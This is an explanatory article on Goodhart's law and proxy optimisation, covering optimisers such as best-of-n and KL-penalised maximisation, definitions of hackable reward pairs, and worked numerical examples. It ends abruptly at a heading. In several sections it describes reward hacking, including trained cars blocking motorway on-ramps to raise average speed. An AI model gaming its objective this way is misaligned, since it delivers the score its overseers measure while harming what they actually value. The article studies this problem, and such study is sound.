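# When optimising a proxy lowers true value: harm under every optimiser and harm under only some

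## What are a proxy, a true value and an optimiser?

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something people value but cannot measure well. Schools use test scores as a proxy for education, and governments use gross domestic product as a proxy for welfare. Proxies let people make decisions that would otherwise be held up because there was no number to base them on. But someone can raise the number while the thing people care about stays the same or gets worse.

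Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes a university department that wants to do good research but can't measure that, so it counts publications. At first, a higher count goes with better research. But staff time is limited, and eventually the staff raise the count by publishing variations of one paper, while significance and originality decline. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that research success equals the number of papers in a year multiplied by their average significance, and that the staff can produce at most 30 papers a year.

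| Papers per year | Average significance | Research success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (start) | 6 | 60 |
| 15 | 5 | 75 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 70 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 45 |

Research success is the *true value*, a function that scores each possible state of the department by what people care about. Nobody needs to write this function down, and Neth presumes that it is usually too complicated for that. The paper count is the *proxy*, the function that the department pushes up instead of true value. The department's *starting point* is the state with 10 papers, and its *budget* is how hard it pushes, measured, for example, in years of pressure or extra papers.

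Whether the push to 20 papers was a mistake depends on the *baseline*. At 20 papers, true value is 10 points above its starting level and 5 below its peak. *Harm* means that true value ends below its starting level, unless another baseline is specified, so pushing to 30 papers does harm but pushing to 20 does not. *Overoptimisation* is the whole range from 15 papers upwards, where the proxy still rises while true value falls from its peak.

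Another baseline is the best state the department could have reached by pursuing research success directly. Suppose that state is worth 80, and a complete push on the proxy leaves the department at 45. Neth calls the shortfall from the best state the ideal proxy loss (80 − 45 = 35) and the shortfall from the starting point the actual proxy loss (60 − 45 = 15). A worse department that began at 40 and also finished at 45 would have the same ideal loss of 35, even though it had improved. Judging harm requires only a ranking of states from worse to better, but measuring the size of a loss requires a scale on which differences are meaningful, as they are for temperature.

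### Three kinds of proxy

The publication count is what Neth calls a subset proxy, because it depends on only some of the features that matter. Significance and originality are *unmentioned features*, because they matter to true value but are not part of the proxy. The omission is dangerous when resources are scarce, because staff could use the time they spend on significance to raise the count instead.

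A proxy can also include every relevant feature but weigh them wrongly. Suppose the department counts papers and books at one point each, although a book is worth five papers and takes as long to write as three. Three papers then score 3 on the proxy against 1 for a book, while their true value is 3 against 5. Staff who try to raise their count will therefore write papers instead of books. In Neth's version, the true value is a weighted sum of two features, and the proxy is a plain sum because nobody knows the weights.

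Lastly, a correlated proxy consists entirely of features that do not matter in themselves but are correlated with something that does. For example, a dean might rank departments by the number of applications to their doctoral programmes, because good departments have tended to attract many. But that correlation held before anyone tried to raise the number, and a department can attract more applications by advertising, without improving its research. Neth warns that optimisation can easily break such correlations for this sort of reason.

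### Optimisers

An *optimiser* is a procedure that takes a proxy, a starting point and a budget, and returns a state, or a probability distribution over outputs, that tends to score higher on the proxy. Both a dean with a spreadsheet and a training algorithm count as optimisers. Optimisers differ in how they search and how far they go, and these differences greatly affect whether a given proxy does harm.

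A *full maximiser* reaches, or converges to, the highest attainable proxy score. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives "arg max", an operation that returns whichever option scores highest, as the simplest model of optimisation. Neth lets the process take time, and counts any sequence of attainable states that converges to a state with the maximal proxy score as full maximisation.

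A *hill climber that stops early* moves from its starting point in small steps, each of which raises the proxy, and stops before it reaches the top. It may stop because it runs out of steps, or because of a signal, as in what Neth calls "chill optimization", where the people in charge stop once true value begins to fall. Chill optimization would leave the department near 15 papers, if somebody can tell whether research success is rising or falling.

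*Selection above a threshold* keeps the members of an existing population whose proxy score meets a threshold, without changing any of them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models a regulator who permits only the states at or above a chosen score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) sets the threshold by the fraction that passes, for instance the top 1%, and a smaller fraction means a larger budget.

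*Best-of-n* draws n candidates, such as a language model's answers to the same question, from a base distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The budget is n. With n = 1, this is the same as sampling once from the base distribution, and for any n it can return only what the base distribution could have produced.

*Maximisation with a penalty on KL divergence* finds the distribution with the highest average proxy score, minus a constant β times its distance from the base distribution. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution, in which each output's base probability is multiplied by e raised to the power (score ÷ β) and the results are rescaled to sum to one. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes the two extremes. As β approaches zero, the procedure becomes a full maximiser over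 the outputs that the base distribution can produce, and as β grows without limit, it returns the base distribution unchanged.

### KL divergence

KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To calculate it, you divide each possible output's new probability by its old one, take the logarithm, and average the results, weighting each by the output's new probability. It is zero if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

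Beirami and colleagues illustrate it with a fair coin. The base distribution gives the outcomes 0 and 1 a probability of one half each, and the proxy score of an outcome is just its number. Best-of-2 returns 0 only if both draws come up 0, which happens a quarter of the time, so the new probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4. The divergence is

0.75 × ln(0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.5) ≈ 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats.

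A KL-penalised maximiser with β of about 0.91 would return the same distribution. Raising n to 4 increases the divergence to about 0.459 nats. The divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, for any n, because that is the divergence of a coin that always lands on 1 from a fair coin.

Many papers compute the divergence of best-of-n as ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound. It is close to the true divergence when each output is so improbable that the n draws rarely contain the same output twice, but for the coin with n = 2 it gives 0.193 instead of 0.131.

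KL divergence grows as an optimiser pushes harder, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, advise against using it to compare budgets across different optimisers. In their experiments with language models, true value rose and then fell under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, but at far larger KL divergences under reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model step by step towards higher-scoring outputs. Changes that don't affect the proxy still add to the divergence, and a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding few nats.

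### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The idea that measures become unreliable under pressure is usually named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when someone starts using it as a means of control. The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits that wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

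Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind such collapses.

- *Regressional*: a high proxy score usually owes something to error, so whoever picks high scores picks error along with true value. A basketball club that drafts players on height alone will find them less good, on average, than their height suggested.
- *Extremal*: the highest proxy scores lie in a region where the old relationship between proxy and true value no longer holds. Someone who uses altitude as a proxy for wind speed will go wrong above the atmospheric boundary layer, where the relation between the two changes.
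- *Causal*: proxy and true value go together without the proxy bringing true value about, so forcing the proxy up achieves nothing. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
- *Adversarial*: other people, with goals of their own, exploit the proxy. In a story about colonial India that may be legend, the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

The risk from each mechanism depends on the optimiser. Regressional and extremal failures require only selection. A causal failure requires an intervention, so a hill climber that acts on the world can cause one, but an optimiser that only chooses among existing options, such as selection above a threshold, cannot do so by itself. Adversarial failures require a second party with something to gain.

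### Three questions about a failing proxy

Goodhart's remark is about a statistical regularity, which can collapse without anything getting worse. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise include cases where further optimisation is merely ineffective. Three questions therefore need separate answers: whether the proxy stops predicting true value, whether true value stops rising, and whether true value falls.

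El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a simple model in which the answers differ. The proxy equals true value plus an error independent of true value, and the optimiser keeps a shrinking fraction of the options, those with the highest proxy scores. The quantities of interest are the average true value of the options kept and the correlation between proxy and true value among them, a number from −1 to 1 for how closely the two move together.

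When true value and error both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, raising the bar pushes the correlation between proxy and true value among the survivors towards zero, but the survivors' average true value keeps rising. If both have an average of zero and equal variance, a formula in Gao and colleagues gives an option with a proxy score of 4 an expected true value of 2, and an option with a score of 6 an expected true value of 3. The correlation falls because the survivors' proxy scores bunch just above the bar, and the small differences between them are a poor guide to which survivor is better. The group as a whole is still better than the one a lower bar would have let through. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign.

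A different error distribution changes the second answer. When true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, stricter selection raises average true value only up to a point. Past that point, the correlation between the proxy and true value is exactly zero, and stricter selection has no effect on the average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that when the error follows a power law, under which enormous errors are rare but not negligible, average true value rises as selection gets stronger, then drops sharply, and finally returns to the level it would have had with no selection. This is overoptimisation without harm, because the gain from selection is lost but the selected options are still no worse on average than options picked at random.

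Papers on this subject don't all define "weak" and "strong" failures in the same way. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call a failure weak when the correlation among top scorers is near zero and strong when it is negative. The formal definitions in Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) use true value instead. A failure is weak if average true value stays below its maximum, and strong only if it falls to its minimum. The power-law example is strong by the first definition and weak by the second.

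## Is a proxy harmful under every optimiser, or only under some?

Whether a proxy does harm depends on the optimiser and how far it optimises the proxy, so the claim "this proxy is harmful" is incomplete without both. Researchers have filled in these details in different ways. The two definitions below provide a common framework for comparing the published ones, and don't come from any single paper. Both assume a given proxy, true value, starting point and class of optimisers.

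- The proxy is *harmful under every optimiser* in the class if each member ends at a true value below that of the starting point.
- The proxy is *harmful under some optimiser* in the class if at least one member does.

If an optimiser returns a probability distribution instead of a single state, the average true value under that distribution decides.

Both definitions require a specified class of optimisers, because adding optimisers to the class makes "every" harder to satisfy and "some" easier. The widest useful class contains all processes that finish with a higher proxy score than they started with. Such a process could finish at any attainable state that scores higher than the start. The proxy is therefore harmful under every optimiser in this class only if all the higher-scoring states are worse than the start, and harmful under some optimiser if at least one is. A full maximiser finishes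 at a top-scoring state, so every full maximiser does harm if all the top-scoring states are worse than the start, and some full maximiser does harm if at least one is.

"Attainable" also needs a careful definition. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes the behaviour that a method could represent from the behaviour that a particular optimiser finds within its budget. An ordinary language model gives some positive probability to every text it is allowed to produce, including nonsense that the proxy scores highly, but an optimiser may never find that nonsense in practice. If the class of optimisers includes every possible one, any proxy that scores some nonsense highly is harmful under at least one of them, so knowing that a proxy is harmful under some optimiser is of little use to a designer.

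The optimiser can even determine which of a proxy's errors matter, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows. If a bad answer's proxy score is above the model's current average but below the best answer's score, the error doesn't affect a full maximiser, which can go wrong only if a bad answer scores at least as high as the best one. But policy gradient, a training method that shifts probability step by step towards answers that score above the current average, can stall around the bad answer and improve much more slowly. If training ends during the stall, the model will tend to give the bad answer.

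### Four options

A small example with invented numbers is enough to separate the cases.

| Option | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | 0 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 9 |

C and D tie for the highest proxy score, 2, so a full maximiser could settle on either. Something incidental decides which, such as the order in which a program lists its options. Settling on C lowers true value by 2 points, while settling on D raises it by 4. A maximiser that picks C with probability p ends with an average true value of 9 − 6p, which is below the starting value of 5 only if p is greater than two thirds. The proxy is therefore harmful under some full maximisers but not all.

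Without D, every full maximiser ends at C and does harm, but an optimiser that stops at B gains 2 points. So "harmful under every optimiser" is true if the optimisers are only the full maximisers, but not if they include everything that raises the proxy. If B were worth 4 instead of 7, the claim would be true in both cases, because any optimiser that leaves S would end at 4, 3 or some average of the two, all worse than S.

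Exact ties are common when a proxy leaves out some features, because two states that differ only in those features always have the same proxy score. If a department's score is its number of papers, a year with 30 trivial papers ties with a year with 30 excellent ones. Whether both years are attainable depends on whether quality and quantity compete for the same hours.

### Budgets and the order of the quantifiers

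The same optimiser can produce different results with a small budget and a large one, so claims about harm often mention a budget. "Each optimiser has a budget past which it does harm" is weaker than "there is one budget past which all the optimisers do harm". The second claim implies the first, but not the reverse.

Suppose a class of hill climbers with different step sizes optimises a proxy, and true value falls below its starting level and stays there once the proxy has risen by more than 10 points. A climber that gains 1 point per step does harm past 10 steps, one that gains 0.1 does harm past 100, and one that gains 0.001 does harm past 10,000. Every climber eventually does harm, but if the class includes climbers with arbitrarily small steps, no number of steps is enough for all of them to have done so. If the class is finite, the slowest climber determines a number of steps past which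 they all do harm. They also share a limit if you measure optimisation in proxy points instead of steps, since every climber does harm past 10 points.

The order matters just as much for preventing harm. Each climber is safe for some number of steps, but a rule such as "stop after 100 steps" protects only against climbers that gain at most 0.1 per step. A designer who doesn't know which optimiser will run needs one budget that is safe for the whole class.

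Some imperfect proxies have no harmful budget. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that equals true value plus a constant. Its values are all wrong, but it ranks every option correctly, so best-of-n with this proxy cannot lower average true value as n grows. Wahi also cites Khalaf and colleagues, who analysed methods that select among a model's outputs. They found that, depending on the conditions, true value rose steadily, rose and then fell, fell from the start, or fell and then rose as the budget grew. In the last case a small budget does harm and a larger one may not, so harm does not always begin only above a certain budget.

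### Hackable pairs

The best-known formal definition in this area, from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), includes neither a starting point nor a budget. The setting is reinforcement learning, where a *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation and a *reward function* scores what happens. A policy's value is the total reward it collects on average, usually with less weight on later rewards.

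Take an environment and a set of policies. A proxy reward function and a true one are *hackable* if the set contains two policies such that switching from one to the other raises the proxy and lowers true value. In symbols, with J₁ for a policy's value under the proxy and J₂ for its value under the true reward function, there exist policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable.

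A proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair if, from at least one starting policy, some process can raise the proxy while lowering true value. Skalse and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the path that optimisation takes. Training in reinforcement learning often gets stuck and then improves suddenly, so they didn't want a guarantee that relies on the optimiser finding the best policy, or on its failing to. The guarantee for an unhackable pair is therefore very strong, because no process that raises the proxy can lower true value, whatever the starting policy.

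The definition does not fix a starting point, so a pair can be hackable even if no optimiser can do harm from the actual starting point. Suppose the options, written as (proxy, true value), are S (0, 5), B (1, 9) and E (2, 7). The pair is hackable because moving from B to E raises the proxy and lowers true value. But B and E both have higher true value than S, so every optimiser that starts at S and leaves it gains, and one that goes on from B to E overoptimises without doing harm.

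Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans some of the three rooms in a house. The robot's total reward is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. They consider simplifying the true reward function by leaving out a room or by ignoring differences between rooms.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
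| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone beats bedroom plus kitchen on the proxy (1 against 0) but is worth less (1 against 2) |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: attic plus bedroom beats the kitchen alone on the proxy (2 against 1) but is worth less (2.5 against 3) |

Small changes in the numbers turn a safe simplification into a hackable one. Roughly, a designer can leave out details if together they matter no more than any single thing the proxy counts.

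Even the safe cases are safe only if the robot either always or never cleans each room. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. In the top row of the table, the proxy omits the kitchen. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on true reward, while one that cleans only the attic, on half of all days, scores 0.5 on both. Switching from the first to the second raises the proxy and halves true reward, so this pair of rewards is now hackable.

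Skalse and colleagues proved that, on the set of all policies, including those that randomise, an unhackable pair of reward functions must rank every policy in the same order, unless one of them gives all policies the same value. So if an informative proxy departs at all from the true ranking, some way of raising the proxy lowers true value.

The proof is short if policies can toss a coin at the start to choose a plan and then stick to it. If neither measure is constant and the pair is unhackable, some policy is best on both measures and some policy is worst on both. We can rescale the measures so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. A coin toss that selects the best policy with probability λ, and otherwise the worst, then scores λ on both. Suppose the measures disagree on some policy, which scores, say, 0.6 on the proxy and 0.4 on true value. The coin toss with λ = 0.5 scores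 0.5 on both, so switching from it to this policy raises the proxy and lowers true value. This contradicts unhackability, so the rescaled measures must agree on every policy.

For policies that randomise afresh at every step, the argument is geometric. A policy's value is a weighted sum of its *visit counts*, which record how often it takes each action in each state. Each reward function therefore has one fixed direction of change in the visit counts that raises value fastest. If this direction differs between the proxy and the true reward function, some small change of policy raises the proxy value and lowers the true value.

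This argument requires only a set of policies with a little room to vary in every direction (a set that contains an open subset). The policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy score, however narrow, also form such a set, so the result still holds if we ignore policies that do badly on the proxy, where a good optimiser would not stop. It also holds for policies that are nearly deterministic but explore a little.

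When the set of policies is finite, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that every true reward function has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. This result covers the set of all deterministic policies in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Such a proxy can be constructed by gradually changing the true reward function into another that reverses its ranking of some pair of policies. Two policies must tie before their ranking can reverse, and a reward function that ties two policies without reversing the ranking of any other pair is unhackable.

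*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small correction to this theorem. The theorem fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line, as they always do when there are only two policies. In that case, a proxy that isn't constant either ranks the two policies in the true order, which makes it equivalent to the true reward function, or reverses them, which makes it hackable. Even with the correction, the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists. A designer with a particular proxy would still have to check the pairs of policies.

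### What hackability leaves open

Nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable on the full set of policies, so knowing that a proxy is hackable does little to help predict what will happen when someone optimises it. Skalse and colleagues accept this, calling their definition "arguably too strict" and hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking".

Their own robot is a good example. The true rewards for cleaning its three rooms are 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy gives one point per room, which makes the pair hackable. But a robot that fully maximises this proxy cleans all three rooms, which also maximises true value. Even the proxy that rewards only the attic can't leave the household worse off than an idle robot would, because cleaning a room never has a negative true reward.

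Another weakness is that the definition is symmetric. It treats behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value the same as behaviour with a high proxy score and a low true value. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing proxy does not reward this. They make an exception for simple behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value. Training might produce such behaviour early, leading people to trust the proxy, and true value might fall later.

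They suggest weighting disagreements by how likely an optimiser is to encounter them, or ignoring those that lower true value by less than some amount ε. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* works out a similar tolerance for errors in an agent's model of its environment, under which two models conflict only if each assigns a different policy the higher value, by more than ε.

A tolerance still needs a baseline, and the best possible policy is a poor choice for one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that theorems measuring performance against the optimum cannot separate beneficial outcomes from detrimental ones. They instead compare an agent's performance with what would happen if nobody deployed it, and call anything below that level detrimental.

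The baseline used by Marklund and colleagues is the value of letting people carry on without the agent, which can exceed the value of the starting point because people may go on improving things. In a toy grid world where human activity gradually moves the state towards a desirable square, staying at the starting state forever is worth about 4.1. Letting the humans carry on adds about 3.7, for a total of 7.8. An agent that froze everything in place would do no harm measured from the starting point, but would be detrimental measured from this baseline.

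### A base policy as the starting point

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also consider unhackability too restrictive, since real proxies almost never meet it. Their alternative starts from a *base policy*, such as typical human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it is positively correlated with true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. This excludes functions that were never reasonable targets, such as the negative of true reward, even though maximising them would lower true reward.

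Laidlaw and colleagues call such a proxy hackable if true value falls below the base policy's level "for some" policy with the highest attainable proxy score. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But autonomous cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moved freely, while the cars stuck on the ramps had arbitrarily long commutes. Average speed rose, but true reward fell far below its level under human driving.

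The words "for some" make this a claim about at least one full maximiser, so a single bad policy among those tied for the highest proxy score is enough to make the proxy hackable. Suppose the base policy chooses among the four options S, B, C and D with equal probability. Its average true value is 6, and the correlation between proxy and true value is about 0.13, so the proxy qualifies. One top-scoring policy always picks C and gets a true value of 3, so the proxy is hackable even though another top-scoring policy always picks D and gets 9.

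*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition with a single optimal policy and without "for some". The two definitions agree when only one policy reaches the top score. When several policies tie, the restated definition can't be applied until someone specifies which one the optimiser returns. This difference matters for safety proofs, because a proof that a proxy is not hackable in the original sense has to cover every tied policy, including any that a particular algorithm would be unlikely to choose.

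### Averaging over possible true values

All these definitions compare a proxy with one particular true value. But people who need a proxy usually can't write down their true value, so they have a range of candidates for it. They can ask whether the proxy does harm for every candidate, for some, or on average. Stuart Armstrong argues in *All I know is Goodhart* that, without further information, maximising the proxy is the better choice on average.

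Suppose true value V equals the proxy U plus an error W, and that every possible error W is as likely as its opposite, −W. The errors then cancel on average, so any policy's expected true value equals its expected proxy score. Maximising U therefore maximises expected true value, even though it does harm under some possible errors.

Armstrong's example is a nail factory whose proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal it produces. The figures here are invented.

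| | Pieces of metal (U) | Nails (V) | Mirror image (2U − V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Moderate optimisation | 200 | 150 | 250 |
| Full maximisation | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

If nails are the true value V, fully maximising the proxy U gives a terrible result, because the factory turns all its metal into straight pieces that aren't nails. Here V = U + W, where W is the error. If the error were −W instead, the true value would be U − W, which equals 2U − V, and full maximisation would give an excellent result. In every row, the average of V and its mirror image, 2U − V, is exactly U.

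If a full maximiser raises U by C and lowers a candidate true value V by d, it raises V's mirror image by 2C + d. The mirror image is as likely as V to be the true value, and it gains more than V loses. This holds for every candidate the maximiser harms, so the probability of harm is at most one half.

Armstrong returned to the mirror image in *The reverse Goodhart problem*, where he separates two claims that people often conflate. The first, that maximising a proxy raises true value no more than maximising true value directly would, is a tautology. The second, that strongly maximising the proxy eventually makes true value fall, is false for many pairs of proxy and true value. For example, if U is the proxy and 2U − V is the true value, true value speeds up when V slows down relative to U, and rises more than twice as fast as U when V falls.

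He also gives a less artificial case, in which someone who cares about average welfare uses the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy. If the worst-off person's welfare grows without limit, so must the average, but a limited increase can lower the average. For example, moving two people from welfare levels of 1 and 9 to 2 and 2 raises the proxy but lowers the average from 5 to 2. This proxy is therefore harmful under some optimisers, even though an optimiser with unlimited resources would eventually raise average welfare by pursuing it.

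A commenter on the post suggested a game with a beginner's strategy and an expert's strategy, where skill at the expert strategy is the proxy for skill at the game. In the commenter's formula, true value is X² + Y and the proxy is X. Suppose a player has 2 hours to divide between the expert strategy (X) and the beginner's (Y). If all the time goes to the beginner's strategy, true value is 2. Moving half an hour to the expert strategy lowers true value to 1.75, but moving all 2 hours raises it to 4. Here the proxy is harmful under the hill climber that stops early but not under the full maximiser.

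### Why human values may break the symmetry

Armstrong argues that people who fear maximising a proxy must know something about their true values, since the fear would be unjustified for an arbitrary function. They expect their values to behave like the nails rather than the mirror image. He does not conclude that maximising proxies is safe.

A designer could use that expectation as information. In the nail factory, full maximisation raises U by 900, so it does harm only if the error W falls by more than 900. A designer who is sure that maximisation would do harm can rule out errors that don't fall that far. The remaining errors no longer cancel, so maximising U is no longer best on average. A stronger optimiser can raise U further, which tightens the restriction on W. A commenter doubted that this would help much, because an agent could switch to another high-scoring policy that the restriction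 doesn't cover. Armstrong agreed that "you can't get too much work from a single bit of information".

One possible reason to expect values to behave like the nails is the way people choose proxies, which many of the replies to Armstrong discuss. Several commenters thought the mirror image, 2U − V, was an unfair example because its formula already contains U. People start with a goal and then look for a proxy, so someone whose goal was 2U − V would probably have picked a different proxy. One commenter compared the construction to drawing the bullseye after taking the shot. Armstrong replied that V is also 2U minus the mirror image, so given U, neither is harder to define than the other.

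A more detailed version of the objection takes gross domestic product (GDP) as the proxy for human flourishing. The two have been correlated in the past, but that alone is no reason to expect them to stay correlated in the extreme conditions a powerful optimiser would create. By contrast, GDP's connection to "twice GDP minus human flourishing" holds under all conditions, because GDP is part of that quantity. This argument explains well why the correlation between a proxy and a human value should fade, but not why true value should end up below its starting level. A value that has become unrelated to the proxy might drift either way.

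The missing step may be that the starting point is unusually good. People have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves, so a change that ignores their values is more likely to undo some of that work than to add to it. A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* argued that a world in which humans have power is orderly, and that random changes tend to make it less so. Another commenter disagreed that the starting level matters much. An agent built to show us as much red as possible could go wrong even where red is rare, because it might arrange to see the red itself instead of showing it to us. That example shows how the agent could fail to deliver what we wanted, but it is less clear that we would end up worse off than at the start, since there was little red to lose.

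Other explanations concern the shape of human values. Armstrong mentions the idea that value is fragile, meaning that a good outcome needs many ingredients at once. Suppose there are two ingredients, each at level 4, and an optimiser raises one to 8 by reducing the other to 0. True value falls from 4 to 0 if it equals the lower level, but rises from 4 to 8 if it equals the higher one. We should therefore expect harm if human values are more like the minimum than the maximum.

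*When Goodharting Is Optimal* (2020) adds that the ideal reward function may be one the designer considered unlikely or one that is hard to optimise, and that it may have diminishing returns. Diminishing returns are a reason not to put all effort into the most likely candidate. For example, a designer might have 100 units of effort to divide between two goals, with a 60% chance that only the first matters and a 40% chance that only the second does. If value is proportional to effort, putting everything into the first goal has an expected value of 60, and an even split has 50. If value is the square root of effort, putting everything into the first goal has an expected value of 6, and an even split has about 7.1, so maximising only the most likely candidate is a mistake even before anyone has learned which goal matters.

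Competition for resources may be the most concrete explanation. In an example from the comments on *All I know is Goodhart*, true value is x + 2y, but y has always been 10 and nobody has noticed that it matters, so the proxy is x. Both x and y draw on a common pool, so x + y can be at most 20.

| | x (proxy) | y | True value (x + 2y) | Mirror image (x − 2y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 10 | 22 | −18 |
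| Pool fully used | 10 | 10 | 30 | −10 |
| Full maximisation | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

True value rises from 22 to 30 while there are spare resources, then falls to 20 as the optimiser takes resources from y. If the pool had been fully used from the start, true value would have fallen immediately. The result also depends on the weights. If true value were 2x + y, it would rise from 14 to 30 and then to 40, and optimising the proxy would do no harm at any stage.

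The mirror image, x − 2y, treats y as bad, so draining y is an improvement. In this example, then, the symmetry between W and −W amounts to assuming that whatever a proxy leaves out is as likely to be bad as good. That seems doubtful for human values. People have usually put effort into the things they care about, and an optimiser that needs resources will find many of them in those things. Whether it then does harm depends on what it takes and how much that was worth. Theorems about omitted features start from this question.

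## How can one proxy be safe for one optimiser and harmful for another?

An error in a proxy does harm only if an optimiser moves towards the options that the proxy overrates. Wahi shows how much this depends on the optimiser with an example of five possible outputs, two proxies and three optimisers, which is small enough to check by hand. This single-author framework paper reports no new experiments on language models, and the example's numbers are constructed, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

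| Output | Base probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The starting point is the base distribution, whose average true value is

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.9 + 0.035 × 0.4 + 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.3085.

An optimiser does harm if it ends below this. Both proxies are close to the true value for most outputs, and each has a worst error of 0.90. Proxy A makes that error on output e, which the base distribution produces once in 200 draws, while proxy B makes it on output a, which accounts for half of all draws.

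The first two optimisers are the familiar best-of-n, with n up to 4,096, and KL-penalised maximiser, with β as low as 0.05. The third, a restricted optimiser, can adjust only one number, t, between −2 and 2. It multiplies the base probabilities of a, b, c, d and e by exp(−t), 1, exp(t), exp(1.5t) and exp(2t) respectively, then rescales them to sum to one. Wahi uses it as a stand-in for rewriting a prompt of limited length, but doesn't claim that real prompts work this way.

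| Optimiser | Proxy A, highest true value | Proxy A, full budget | Proxy B, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 0.607 | 0.603 | 0.042 |
| KL-penalised | 0.666 | 0.398 | 0.095 |
| Best-of-n | 0.680 | 0.100 | 0.000 |

With these budgets, proxy A is harmful under one of the three optimisers and proxy B is harmful under all of them.

### Best-of-n, step by step

Proxy A ranks the outputs, from lowest to highest, in the order a, b, c, d, e. The probability that a single draw scores no higher than a is 0.5. For b it is 0.8, for c 0.96, for d 0.995 and for e 1.

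Best-of-2 returns b if both draws score no higher than b, unless both are a. The first of these probabilities is 0.8² = 0.64 and the second is 0.5² = 0.25, so best-of-2 returns b with probability 0.39. The same subtraction gives 0.96² − 0.8² = 0.2816 for c, 0.0684 for d and 0.01 for e. The average true value is then

0.39 × 0.5 + 0.2816 × 0.9 + 0.0684 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.477.

Beirami and colleagues proved the general formula for any finite set of outputs with distinct scores. Best-of-n returns a given output with probability Fⁿ − F′ⁿ, where F is the probability that one draw scores no higher than that output, and F′ is the same probability for the output ranked just below it.

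| n | a | b | c | d | e | Proxy A | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.160 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.300 | 0.3085 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.390 | 0.282 | 0.068 | 0.010 | 0.474 | 0.4768 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.164 | 0.554 | 0.239 | 0.039 | 0.776 | 0.6798 |
| 32 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.270 | 0.581 | 0.148 | 0.899 | 0.4906 |
| 87 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.618 | 0.353 | 0.945 | 0.3083 |
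| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.1020 |

Collecting the terms gives true value as a function of n:

0.1 + 0.3 × 0.995ⁿ + 0.5 × 0.96ⁿ − 0.4 × 0.8ⁿ − 0.5 × 0.5ⁿ.

The two negative terms shrink quickly, because a few extra draws are enough to avoid returning a or b. This is why true value rises at first. The two positive terms shrink more slowly, as d and then e displace the good output c. True value peaks at n = 8, and best-of-n with proxy A overoptimises from that point. At n = 86 true value is still 0.3099, just above the base. It first falls below the base at n = 87, and from there best-of-n does harm.

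### Was the restricted optimiser safer?

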